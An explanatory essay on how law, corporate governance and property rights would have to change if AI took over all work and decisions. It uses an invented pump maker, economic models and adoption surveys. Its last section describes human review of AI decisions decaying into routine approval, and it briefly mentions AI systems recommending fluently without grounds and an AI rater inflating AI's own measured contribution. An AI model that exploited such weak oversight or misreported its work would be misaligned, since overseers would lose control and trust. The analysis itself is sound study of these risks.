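# How institutions would have to change if AI replaced human labour and decisions

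## What full AI labour substitution means and which institutions it touches

Full labour substitution is a state of an economy in which AI systems and robots do all the work the economy needs, including management decisions such as whom to hire, what to buy and which products to drop. No economy is in that state, and researchers disagree about whether and when one will reach it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a common name for AI that can do most or all economically valuable work. A society could have AGI for a long time without full labour substitution, because substitution also depends on the society's firms and laws.

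Much of the gap between the two is legal and social. For a company to run with nobody working in it, someone or something must be able to sign its contracts and answer for its mistakes, and courts and public offices must accept those acts as valid. The people who wrote the present rules assumed that humans would do these things, so some of the rules would have to change. It is unclear whether promises made under the old rules, such as a long supply contract or an engineer's stock grant, would keep their value.

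### Tasks, jobs and decision rights

A job is a bundle of tasks, and machines usually take over individual tasks. A bookkeeper codes invoices and also phones customers who are three months late in paying. If software codes the invoices perfectly, the bookkeeper still has a job. The index in *The Delegation Divide* (2026) therefore rates individual tasks on four levels, from no meaningful role for AI to full delegation. At one of the lower levels, a person produces the output while the AI offers drafts and suggestions at each step. Studies that score whole occupations find much less risk of automation once they account for the variety of tasks within each one.

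Automating a job means automating all the tasks in it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked AI researchers when "full automation of labor" would arrive, defined as the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, so labour could count as fully automatable while everyone was still working. They were also told to ignore any part of an occupation where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member. Both instructions make sense in a survey about technology, but they leave out the institutional part of the problem. A machine might weigh testimony better than any juror and still be unable to serve, because the law determines who may sit on a jury.

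A decision right is the recognised power to settle a question for an organisation, such as whom to hire or what to sign. The idea comes from organisation theory, and *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) traces it from Herbert Simon's work on the limits of human reasoning in the 1940s to Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole in the 1990s. Aghion and Tirole distinguished formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the outcome. A director who signs whatever she is given still has formal authority but has lost real authority.

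An AI system's share of the work can differ greatly from its share of control. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) borrows from earlier automation research a split into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. In purchasing, an AI system might collect the quotes, compare them and send the order while a manager only chooses the supplier, but the manager would still control purchasing. An AI system whose only power was to approve or refuse spending would do very little work but control a good part of the company. The same article describes an AI "critic" in a team of AI agents, which may find a problem but have no authority to stop the work.

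A company can automate tasks, and even whole jobs, and remain under the same control as before. If robots replace every welder, the production manager still gives the orders, but to fewer people. Only a transfer of decision rights changes who runs the company. Writing about automation tends to miss this because, as *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) points out, it assumes that a human owns the decision rights and that machines help with or take over tasks. People may also hand over execution and keep authority, according to *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), or stay closely involved while an AI leads. A single scale of automation does not capture these combinations.

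*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation to include both assigning tasks and transferring authority, responsibility and accountability. Authority is the easiest of these to transfer, since a company can do it by changing a setting in its payment software. Accountability is harder to transfer because there must be somebody whom others can dismiss, fine or sue.

### One day at a company

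Brennick Pumps, an invented company, employs forty people and builds water pumps in a rented hall. Two founders own 70,000 of its 100,000 shares, an investment fund owns 20,000, and employees own or are earning the remaining 10,000.

The head of production at Brennick Pumps hires a welder, but the welder's employer is the company. Brennick can be an employer because it has legal personality, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. It acquired that capacity when its founders entered it in a public register of companies. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes firms as fictional entities created by corporate law, which have to register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts. Few strangers would sign a contract with a firm they couldn't sue. If Brennick fails to pay the welder, he can take the company to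 a labour court.

At eleven the purchasing manager signs a two-year contract for metal castings with a foundry several hundred kilometres away. His signature binds the company but does not make him personally liable for the debt, because the law of agency allows one person to bind another within the limits of his authority. His authority includes what the company has actually given him and what the foundry can reasonably believe he has. The two firms barely know each other, but a civil court can enforce the contract. *Institutions* (North, 1991) describes how village trade relied on close acquaintance, while trade among strangers over long distances needed impersonal enforcement because the gain from cheating would otherwise have been too great.

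A dairy reports that a pump made by Brennick has burst and ruined a week's production, and it claims damages from the company. The founders could lose the value of their shares but ordinarily not their houses, because the law limits shareholders' liability to what they put in. If Brennick loses in court and does not pay, the court can order officers to seize and sell its lathes, because they belong to the company. A property right is a recognised claim to use a thing, sell it and keep others from using it. Creditors consider the company's property when deciding whether to give it credit.

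At three the payroll runs. Forty wages go out, and a share of each goes to the tax office.

At five o'clock, a software engineer reaches her second anniversary at Brennick. When she joined, the company gave her an equity grant, which is a promise of shares, or of rights to shares or profits, that an employee usually earns over several years. Her grant is for 1,000 shares, and 250 of them vest, or become hers, on each anniversary if she still works there. She now owns 500, and the company records that number beside her name in its share register.

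The shares give her a vote at the annual meeting and a part of any dividend. The meeting elects the directors, the directors appoint the chief executive, and the chief executive delegates powers to the production head and the purchasing manager. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) explains that corporate law encourages owners to delegate control in this way because managers, unlike a fixed programme, can adapt to unexpected events.

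An institution is a lasting set of rules along with the people or bodies that apply them. The register, the courts and the tax office are all institutions in this sense. North defined institutions more broadly, as "humanly devised constraints", counting customs and codes of conduct as well as formal law, and in his Nobel lecture he included enforcement in the definition. Enforcement matters for Brennick, where every act of the day has value only because someone would enforce it. The engineer could sue her employer, and a small dairy could sue a much larger manufacturer, and each could expect the judge to apply the same rules to both sides. Lawyers call this the rule of law, which means government by public, general and stable rules that bind the powerful and that independent courts apply.

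### The same company without its people

If a company replaces its welders with robots, its contracts, registration and standing in court stay the same, but it no longer pays welders' wages. The tax office collects nothing on those wages, and the labour court has no welders' claims to hear. The effect is small when one firm does this. If every firm did it for every job, most households would no longer get their income from wages, and governments would lose the taxes they levy on pay.

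Next, an AI system replaces the purchasing manager and agrees terms with the foundry. The law of agency is hard to apply here because it depends on how much authority the agent had, and it was designed for human agents. Users increasingly give AI agents very broad instructions. Hadfield and Koh give the example of an order to go and make a million dollars, and it is hard to say what falls outside its scope. They describe two solutions. The state could require every AI agent to be registered to a person or firm that is liable for everything it does, though few legal systems hold anyone liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent. Or the state could grant AI agents legal personality, in which case the agents would need assets of their own for a court to seize. Corporations are the obvious precedent for giving legal rights to non-human agents, and *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues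 for giving AI systems the same basic private-law rights.

Either repair would have to start with identity. States built legal identity for humans. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames so that it could tax and conscript people, and Athens let only registered citizens own land and enforce contracts in court. Hadfield and Koh observe that AI agents have no such register yet.

The head of production could hand over hiring to an AI system while there are still people to hire. The Indian Express, in *AI hiring humans?* (2026), reported that Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, put an AI agent called Luna in charge of a gift shop, where it advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by telephone and picked two employees. People helped with signing the lease and the permits. At Brennick, an AI system might likewise choose the next welder well, but the employment contract would still need a party that the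 welder can take to court.

Then the company finds that it no longer needs the engineer. She keeps her 500 vested shares. The other 500 would normally lapse when her job ends, since she earns them by staying. Brennick wrote that condition to stop people from leaving for a rival. Once there are no jobs to stay in, even people who want to stay can't meet it.

Removing the directors does more damage, because shareholders keep control of a company by voting directors out and by suing those who break their duties. An AI system that makes the board's decisions has no salary or reputation to lose in the way a director does, and no savings from which to pay damages. Where the law requires human directors, a founder might keep her seat and approve whatever the system proposes, which would leave her with only formal authority. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* describes another route, in which a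 company could spin off parts of its business into separate entities and govern them by detailed instructions in a charter, by-laws or a contract, since delegating to managers becomes less valuable where the parameters of a decision are computable. Shareholders would then have to control the instructions, because there would be no manager to dismiss.

The shareholders can stay, since owning shares is not work, but their shares are entries in a register. *Post AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* argues more generally that a property right often amounts to a row in a database run by a state or a corporation, and that its enforcement depends on the state's monopoly on violence and its will to act as an independent enforcer.

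Judges, registrars and the officers who seize property also do work that the economy needs. If AI systems replace them, the statutes can stay the same, but the protections for judicial independence would no longer work. Secure tenure and a guaranteed salary shield a human judge from pressure. An AI judge draws no salary, and somebody maintains it, updates it and can switch it off. Whether the powerful still lose cases would then depend on who controls the system and who can overrule them. The problem of limiting the power of those in control is older than AI. North argued that a capital market will not develop where rulers can seize assets at will. Either rulers restrain themselves, which seldom lasted, or others limit their power, as Parliament did in England after 1688.

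### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about a fully automated economy often answer one question and treat two others as settled along with it.

Whether AI can do the work is a question about machines that tests and measurements can largely answer. Many forecasts cover only this question. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) criticises a group of expert-based predictions for covering technological feasibility while leaving out economic feasibility, regulation and social acceptance.

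Whether organisations hand decisions to AI depends on boards, insurers, legislators and rival firms. Brennick could own a system that buys castings better than any human and still require a manager to sign every order. It could also give hiring to a system that does it badly, because the system is cheap. Even specialists may confuse adoption with capability. Grace and colleagues found that respondents expected full automation of occupations to come much later than machines outperforming humans at all tasks, although the two definitions are close. One possible explanation they give is that some respondents thought the question about occupations required adoption, contrary to its wording.

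Neither AI capability nor the handover of decisions to AI determines whether existing claims, including the foundry's contract, the fund's 20,000 shares and the engineer's 500, will still be honoured. *Give AIs a Stake in the Future* argues that if AI systems outcompete humans economically, humanity's whole stake in the future relies on the present system of laws, contracts and property rights surviving. A government could confiscate Brennick's shares tomorrow, while the company still has forty people on the payroll, or Brennick could pay dividends for a century with no staff. *Post AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* criticises most economic models for taking well-defined and enforced property rights as given. A model of full automation built on that assumption can show how much Brennick's owners would earn, but not whether they would still own the company.

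## Why more capable AI does not by itself bring full substitution

Suppose an AI system comes on the market that buys metal castings better than Brennick's purchasing manager does. Much has to happen before the manager's job disappears, and only part of it depends on how good the system is.

### From a capable system to a company without people

To replace a purchasing officer fully, an AI system must be technically able to do the whole job. It is easy to test whether the system can compare quotes, but it may be unable to phone a foundry that has delivered late or notice that a supplier's new alloy will crack.

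The system also has to be reliable at a price Brennick will pay. If an order takes twenty steps and the system gets each one right 99 times in 100, independently of the others, it completes about 82 orders in 100 without a mistake. At 99.9 percent per step, it completes about 98. A buyer who has seen one good demonstration can't tell these two systems apart. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey, reports that about one in five said running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Michael Chui, a co-author, adds that the price per token, the small unit of text by which AI companies bill, has fallen, but consumption has grown faster.

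Then Brennick has to adopt the system, which means connecting it to the stock records and changing how the production hall asks for parts. Many firms don't change their routines. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 6 percent of survey respondents credit AI with at least 5 percent of operating profit and with "significant" value. Nearly three-quarters of this group reported fundamentally redesigning workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. The comparison can't show that the redesign caused the profit, and McKinsey sells advice on such redesigns.

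Even after the company adopts AI, the manager may keep the right to decide, because the directors want someone to hold responsible or because he is good at defending his budget. If he has to review every order, the company can buy only as fast as he can review them. Finally, the law may reserve a decision for a human, or leave the foundry unsure whether an order placed by software binds Brennick.

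Better AI directly improves ability and reliability. It affects the other steps only through people, who may adopt a system because it is profitable, or lobby for a law that permits or forbids it. The steps can also happen in a different order. Full labour substitution requires all of them for every kind of work the economy needs. If the law reserved even one indispensable occupation for humans, an economy that automated everything else would still not reach full substitution.

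### Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI

Economists can leave out most of these obstacles to see where an economy would settle without them. Restrepo (2025) does this for growth and wages in *We Won’t be Missed*. He is an economist at Yale and sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic.

In his model, people or compute (computing capacity) can do each kind of work, and the amount done is

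X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the compute that goes into the work, and α is the compute it takes to replace one unit of labour. If α is infinite, machines can't do the work at any price. AGI, by Restrepo's definition, means that α is finite for every kind of work. He also assumes that compute grows without limit, although at any given moment there is only so much of it.

Even a finite α can be very large. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and, using a 2023 estimate, the economy's total computing capacity at about 10²¹. On those figures, all the world's computers together matched between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. People could therefore know how to automate everything and still lack the compute to do it. Restrepo finds that wages would then change smoothly, because machines would take over each worker's tasks one after another, starting with those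 that need the least compute. If compute were plentiful and only the algorithms were missing, a worker's wage could drop suddenly when someone found the algorithm for the worker's last remaining task.

Restrepo calls a type of work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless the amount of that work grows too or its price climbs without limit. He lists energy, logistics, decision-making and policing among the likely examples. Work is supplementary if the economy can grow indefinitely while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays bounded, and he suggests crafts, hospitality and judicial work as examples.

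Suppose people kept all the delivery work while machines did everything else. The number of people is limited, so deliveries would level off while factories produced more and more goods. An extra delivery would become extremely valuable, and somebody would use compute to make deliveries. The same reasoning applies to every bottleneck, so compute would end up doing work in all of them, though some supplementary work may stay with people.

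From then on, a worker is worth a certain quantity of compute, and output becomes a sum:

Y = A × (Q + H) + N

Here Q is the economy's total compute, H is the compute needed to replace the workers who compete with machines, A is the output that one unit of compute adds, and N is what the remaining workers contribute, mainly through supplementary work that nobody automates. Before AGI, labour and machines can make each other more productive, as when a better lathe lets its operator produce more. In the AGI economy, more compute raises output without raising the value of anyone's work.

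The wage follows from the same equation. If it takes 50 units of compute to replace a Brennick welder for an hour, and each unit adds $0.40 to output, no employer would pay him more than $20 an hour, because compute worth $20 could do the same work. If an employer paid him only $15, a rival could hire him for $16 and free compute worth $20, so competition would raise his wage to $20. A worker who can do several jobs does the one that would take the most compute. If replacing an engineer takes 30 units an hour for writing test reports and 80 for negotiating with suppliers, she will negotiate and earn $32 an hour.

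If a better algorithm cut the compute needed to do the welder's work from 50 units to 5 and nothing else changed, his wage would fall to $2. If algorithms improved tenfold for all work at once, his wage would stay at $20, because each unit of compute would produce ten times as much. A worker's wage therefore falls when the compute needed to automate his work falls relative to the compute needed for everyone else's.

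People in supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them with compute. A hotel receptionist might earn $15 an hour when the compute to replace her would cost $20, so the hotel still employs her. If her pay rose above $20, the hotel would buy the compute.

Now take an economy of 100 such welders and let its compute grow.

| Units of compute | Output per hour | Total wages per hour | Labour share |
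|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 | 50% |
| 95,000 | $40,000 | $2,000 | 5% |
| 4,995,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,000 | 0.1% |

All hundred people have work in every row, at the same $20 an hour. The labour share, the part of national income that pays for human work, falls towards zero because the rest of that income grows. If all the welders stayed at home, output would fall by half in the top row and by a thousandth in the bottom row, which is what Restrepo means by his title. An economy could therefore have a labour share near zero without full labour substitution.

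Restrepo concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AGI, produce as they used to and be better off. The argument fails if the zone needs land or energy and the AGI economy can outbid it for them. Restrepo concedes this, but thinks AGI would expand the supply of such resources. The result concerns total wages, so individual workers could still lose a great deal.

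### What the model takes as given

Restrepo describes a competitive equilibrium, in which the economy produces as much as it can and everyone earns what they add to output. Nobody has to be persuaded to adopt anything. The steps from adoption to legal permission are already complete, and several institutions are already in place. Owners of compute collect the income from it, so there must be property rights and someone to enforce them. The welder gets his $20, so employers must honour their contracts. He can leave for a rival employer, so he must be legally free to quit and there must be rivals to hire him. If one firm owned most of the compute and did most of the hiring, it could pay him less than he contributes, and the wage formula would no longer apply.

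One of these assumptions fits poorly with the rest of the model. Restrepo counts policing among the likely bottlenecks, so compute would eventually do the policing that protects the ownership of compute. He proposes spreading the gains through a universal income or by treating compute as a public resource, like land. Either would require a state able to take income from the people who own nearly everything.

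Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected to this way of reasoning in his February 2026 essay *Post AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*. He argues that economists reduce a complicated world to a few variables, and that the hard part is choosing what to leave out. The mathematics that follows is usually correct, but the usual choices suit an economy of humans, and several may no longer be suitable after AGI.

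Ronald Coase explained in 1937 that firms exist because it is sometimes cheaper to organise work under a manager than to buy each piece of it on a market. AI might make both much cheaper, and nobody knows whether firms would then grow, shrink or stop being distinct organisations. Economists also assume that they can count the participants in a market, but it is unclear whether a thousand copies of an AI system, which may later merge, are one competitor or a thousand. They also distinguish capital, which people can own, from labour, which they can't. AI systems can be property and still learn and make decisions as employees do. If they came to own assets and pursue goals of their own, their spending might count as consumption, whereas economists have so far measured welfare by what humans consume.

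Kulveit's best example is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. It works because the better party's time is limited. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him and operating instead. An AI system that can copy itself can take on the extra task for only the cost of running another copy. The principle still holds, but a human's labour might be worth a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage, too little to justify the trouble of hiring anyone. Restrepo's formula gives the same result for any worker whom a few cents of compute can replace. Kulveit and Restrepo disagree about how common such workers would be.

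Kulveit also considers a hypothetical analysis that depends on ten assumptions, each 60 percent likely to be right, any of which could reverse the conclusion if it were wrong. The probability that all ten hold, making the analysis valid, is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent.

That multiplication requires the assumptions to be independent, and they probably aren't. A state strong enough to protect property is likely to enforce contracts and restrain monopolies too. For example, there could be two equally likely futures. In one, institutions stay strong and each assumption is 95 percent likely. In the other, they weaken and each is 25 percent likely. Each assumption is still 60 percent likely overall, but the chance that all ten hold is about 30 percent, roughly fifty times Kulveit's 0.6 percent. If the ten were always either all true or all false, the chance would be 60 percent. Dependence can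 also lower the probability. Kulveit suspects that some economists combine assumptions that contradict each other, in which case the probability is zero. Since the true figure could lie anywhere from zero to 60 percent, his estimate is best read as a warning about long lists of assumptions.

A conclusion can also hold when an assumption fails. Restrepo's conclusion that labour's share of income falls doesn't depend on who owns the compute or whether AI systems consume anything, because the income goes to compute either way. His conclusion that society gets richer depends on both, at least if "society" means people. Kulveit doesn't object to narrow models with clearly marked assumptions, and Restrepo states his at the outset. The problem arises when others repeat the result as a forecast without its premises.

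### What firms have done so far

The measured share of firms that use AI depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and until November 2025 it asked whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use in "any of its business functions". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts both series. About 12 percent of firms with at least 250 employees answered yes in September 2025, and about 30 percent did in February 2026 under the broader wording. Because the question changed, the difference between the two figures can't be read as growth.

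Under the broader question, AI use has risen steadily. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share at 17 to 20 percent of all firms between December 2025 and early May 2026. A later tabulation of the same survey, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, shows it rising from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. Willison's average of the latest six surveys is 23.8 percent for firms of Brennick's size (20 to 49 employees) and 40.7 percent for firms with at least 250. The series then broke again when, after an executive order of September 2026, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported that "do not know" answers rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent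 in the first survey after the change, though nobody has established that the new name was the cause.

Other surveys give much higher numbers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18 percent of firms use AI, or 32 percent when weighted by employment, because large firms use it more. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69 percent of their firms used AI. 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper article that also promotes a training course, reports that an October revision of the paper, now covering seven countries, gives a figure of 78 percent.

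Most of these surveys count a firm as a user if anyone there uses AI. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of an hour and a half a week. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of small firms that had been through the bank's training programme. Of those that used AI, 18 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations. Tinkoff and colleagues asked about agents, AI systems that plan and carry out several steps of work by themselves. At companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40 percent of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22 percent.

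Spending is even more uneven. Inc. Russia reports October 2026 figures from the payments company Ramp, which tracks more than 85,000 American businesses. The median business spent $16.32 per employee a month on AI, while the median among the top 1 percent of spenders was $10,200. That top 1 percent supplied about 80 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earned from Ramp's customers.

AI's effects on profits and jobs have lagged well behind its use. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 37 percent of respondents credited AI with any effect on operating profit, about the same as the year before, although 80 percent believed it had made them personally more productive. Nine in ten executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years.

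Firms have become fairly good at predicting whether they will use AI. According to TechInformed, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that just over 20 percent of firms in late 2025 expected to be using it six months later, and just over 21 percent were. Firms have been much worse at predicting job losses. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 percent reported that it had. This year 39 percent expect cuts. One failed forecast is little evidence about whether they will be wrong again, and the tools may have improved enough for them to be right.

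Programming allows a closer comparison between what AI can do and what results from its use, because AI has gone further there than in most other work and programmers leave records at every stage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, between 2022 and 2026. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. In those four years the tools went from suggesting the next line to working alone on a whole assignment. Line-completion tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40 percent. The total gain rose to about 140 percent with agents that work alongside the developer, and to 180 percent with agents that work unattended.

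The same developers published only about 30 percent more releases, the packaged versions that users install. Agents working alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741 percent but releases by only 20 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller rise in releases to later stages done by people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human effort that follows it, so more of one makes up for very little of the other. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, doubling the code without adding human effort raises final output by 21 percent, and an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26 percent.

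They couldn't measure software quality directly, had no figures for most software that companies write for internal use, and warn that other industries may differ. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if AI capability had advanced faster than the stages that people control.

### How long slow adoption can last

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will spread slowly. They distinguish progress in AI methods from developing useful products, and both from adoption and gradual spread through an economy. Methods can improve in months, but organisations change their routines and rules much more slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades. Electricity is the usual precedent. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine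 with an electric motor and changed nothing else in the building. According to 24 Chasa, the economist Paul David found that American factories became noticeably more productive only in the 1920s, some four decades after electrification began, and that the large gains came when owners redesigned the factories.

In *Taking AGI Literally*, an unfinished draft, Cunningham, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, assumes for the sake of argument that AGI spreads slowly and calculates how output would grow. Potential output, meaning what the economy could produce if everyone made full use of AGI, doubles every year. Actual output closes about 3.5 percent of the gap each year, so half the gap would remain after twenty years if potential output stopped growing. After five years potential output is 32 times its starting level, and actual output has more than doubled. After ten years actual output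 is around fifty times its starting level or more. That is only 5 to 7 percent of potential output, but it is doubling almost every year.

The calculation is right, but it depends heavily on the fixed percentage. In the tenth year alone, firms would have to absorb additional output worth more than twenty times the original economy. If organisations can reorganise only so much in a year, the size of the gap no longer affects how fast the economy grows. An economy that could grow by only 5 percent a year would be 63 percent larger after a decade, whatever AI was capable of. We can't tell from earlier technologies which assumption is right, because none of them had a potential that doubled annually.

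On bottlenecks, Cunningham argues that if production still waits for a human, then AI can't yet do everything a human can, and AGI hasn't arrived. This is convincing where people remain because machines can't do the work, but not where a board or a legislature has reserved the decision for people. A software company's human reviewer might be slower and less accurate than any AI reviewer and still be the only one with the power to approve a release. Cunningham thinks regulation would come under growing strain, because the more AI could produce, the more a firm would gain by evading the rules or moving to a country without them.

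Competition can bring substitution even when existing organisations are slow to change. A new pump maker that buys, schedules and hires through AI systems from its first day has no old routines to change or purchasing manager to persuade. If its pumps cost much less than Brennick's, the dairies will switch, and Brennick's reluctance will not hold back the rest of the market. Suppose such companies held 1 percent of a market and doubled their share every year. After six years they would hold 64 percent, even if no older firm had changed. Some current evidence is consistent with the start of this process. Yotzov and colleagues found higher AI use among younger firms, and a tiny minority of Ramp's customers already spends hundreds of times as much on AI per employee as the median customer. But those firms still have employees, and a young company that uses AI heavily is still very different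 from one that operates without people.

New companies also need customers. Demirer and colleagues studied four large software marketplaces where almost anyone can publish, and found a broad increase in new applications since the middle of 2025. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of them found hardly any users. The data don't show whether many of the additional programs are poor or people take time to discover good ones, but in both cases easier production had not made software easier to sell.

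A new pump maker would face indifferent customers, and it would also need a hall, a bank account and suppliers willing to give it credit. Property owners and bankers can be as slow with a newcomer as they are with Brennick. Even the gift shop run by the AI agent Luna needed people for the lease and the permits. A rule that requires a human signature applies to every firm in the country, so the newcomer would have to get the rule changed or set up somewhere else.

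## How human decisions weaken inside organisations

A law can require a human signature on every order without making the signer choose the supplier. Brennick's purchasing manager could sign orders for years and keep his right to decide, while the AI system that fills in the form actually made the decisions. This could happen without a directors' vote or anyone intending it.

### From advice to routine approval

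Suppose Brennick buys a system that recommends a foundry for each order. In the first months, the manager reads the quotes himself, compares his choice with the recommendation and overrules it about once a week. He probably buys better than he did without the advice.

Then an update fills in the recommended foundry on the order form. The manager can accept it with one click, but has to type a reason to choose another. He has the same powers as before, but disagreeing now takes him five minutes. If his own choice turns out badly, he also has to explain it, whereas nobody asks him to explain an order that followed the recommendation.

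Suppose a manager checks an AI's purchase orders against suppliers' quotes. After 300 good orders in a row, he stops opening the quotes. Psychologists use the term automation bias for relying on a machine's output instead of checking it, which leads people to follow its mistakes and miss problems it doesn't flag. This is hard to tell apart from justified trust, since 300 good orders are a real reason to check less. But they are weaker evidence than they look. Even if one order in a hundred were bad, there would be about a 5 percent chance of 300 good ones in a row.

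Two years later he no longer knows what a casting should cost, and the assistant who will succeed him has never negotiated with a foundry. Brennick could undo the earlier changes in an afternoon by clearing the order form, but rebuilding the skill would take years and require someone at the company who could teach it.

### Aghion and Tirole's model

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) uses a simple model to show that a boss can have good reasons to approve proposals she hasn't examined. A principal, such as a chief executive, has the formal right to choose among several projects, and an agent, such as a division manager, investigates them for her. At first neither knows which projects are good, and some are so bad that picking one blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The principal has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the agent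 has probability e. Each has to work to raise their own probability.

If the principal is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because she expects to gain something from it and would gain nothing by refusing. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The agent therefore decides, in effect, in (1 − E) × e of cases. With an agent who is informed 95 percent of the time, the outcomes are:

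| | E = 0.5 | E = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal decides | 50% | 5% |
| Agent in effect decides | 47.5% | 90.25% |
| No project | 2.5% | 4.75% |

Her formal rights are identical in both columns. What she loses by knowing less depends on how well the agent's interests match hers. Aghion and Tirole measure this with α, the fraction of her best possible profit B that she can expect from the agent's favourite project. Before the cost of her own effort, her expected profit is

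E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

If B is $100 and α is 0.9, she expects $92.75 when E is 0.5 and $86.23 when E is 0.05. If investigating more would cost her over $6.53, she is right not to do it. If α were 0.5, not doing it would cost her $23.63.

She also has less reason to look when the agent is better informed. Each percentage point of E is worth (1 − αe) × B / 100 to her. With α at 0.9, that is 55 cents if the agent is informed half the time and 14.5 cents if he is informed 95 percent of the time. A company that checks its AI system less as the system improves may simply be maximising its profit.

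Aghion and Tirole also show that a subordinate gains real authority when the boss supervises too many people or has to decide quickly. They mention company directors who get involved only after the annual report arrives, when they can do little except approve it. AI can add to both pressures, because one manager may supervise a hundred agents that each produce a proposal within seconds.

The model applies to an AI agent because control goes to whoever holds the information, and software can hold it as well as a person can. Here α describes how far the system's recommendations serve the company. α could be low because the system was poorly trained, or because its vendor earns commissions from certain foundries.

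Other parts of the model don't apply to AI. The human agent works for private benefits such as perks or a better career, and he investigates harder when his boss is less likely to overrule him. The firm therefore benefits when she knows less, and Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run firm always keeps its bosses somewhat overloaded. An AI system's chance of being informed depends on its design, its data and its computing power. If the purchasing manager stopped checking, Brennick would lose control without gaining any initiative.

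The human agent in the model also knows when he has learned nothing, and prefers to admit it. A language model can recommend a foundry just as fluently when it has no good basis for the choice, so approving its proposals is riskier than approving the agent's. The model also covers only one decision, so it omits the loss of skill over time. If investigating gets harder without practice, a low E in one year leads to a lower E in the next.

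### How much one person can review

A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each decision can review 48 in an eight-hour day. That is 96 percent of the decisions in a firm that makes 50 a day, but only about 1 percent in a firm that makes 5,000. If one reviewer had to cover all 5,000, each decision would get less than six seconds. To give each one ten minutes, the firm would need 105 reviewers.

If 2 percent of the 5,000 daily decisions are wrong, that makes 100 bad decisions a day, and someone who checks 48 at random will find about one of them. The firm can let proposals pile up or hire a hundred more reviewers, but either choice loses much of what it gained from automation. It can also let most decisions through with little or no review. Even a law that requires human review of every decision may not specify how long a review must take.

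In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by its AI system, Claude. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the index's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent in August. It had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

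Anthropic measured AI's share of its own research and development using Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) adds that the company concedes there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. An AI rater that overestimated AI's contribution would push the index up. Outside evaluators could help, since Anthropic promises them access comparable to an employee's, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Even a perfectly accurate index would leave the question of control open, because it measures how much of the work AI does, and a supervisor at AL4 might understand half of what she approves or only a twentieth.

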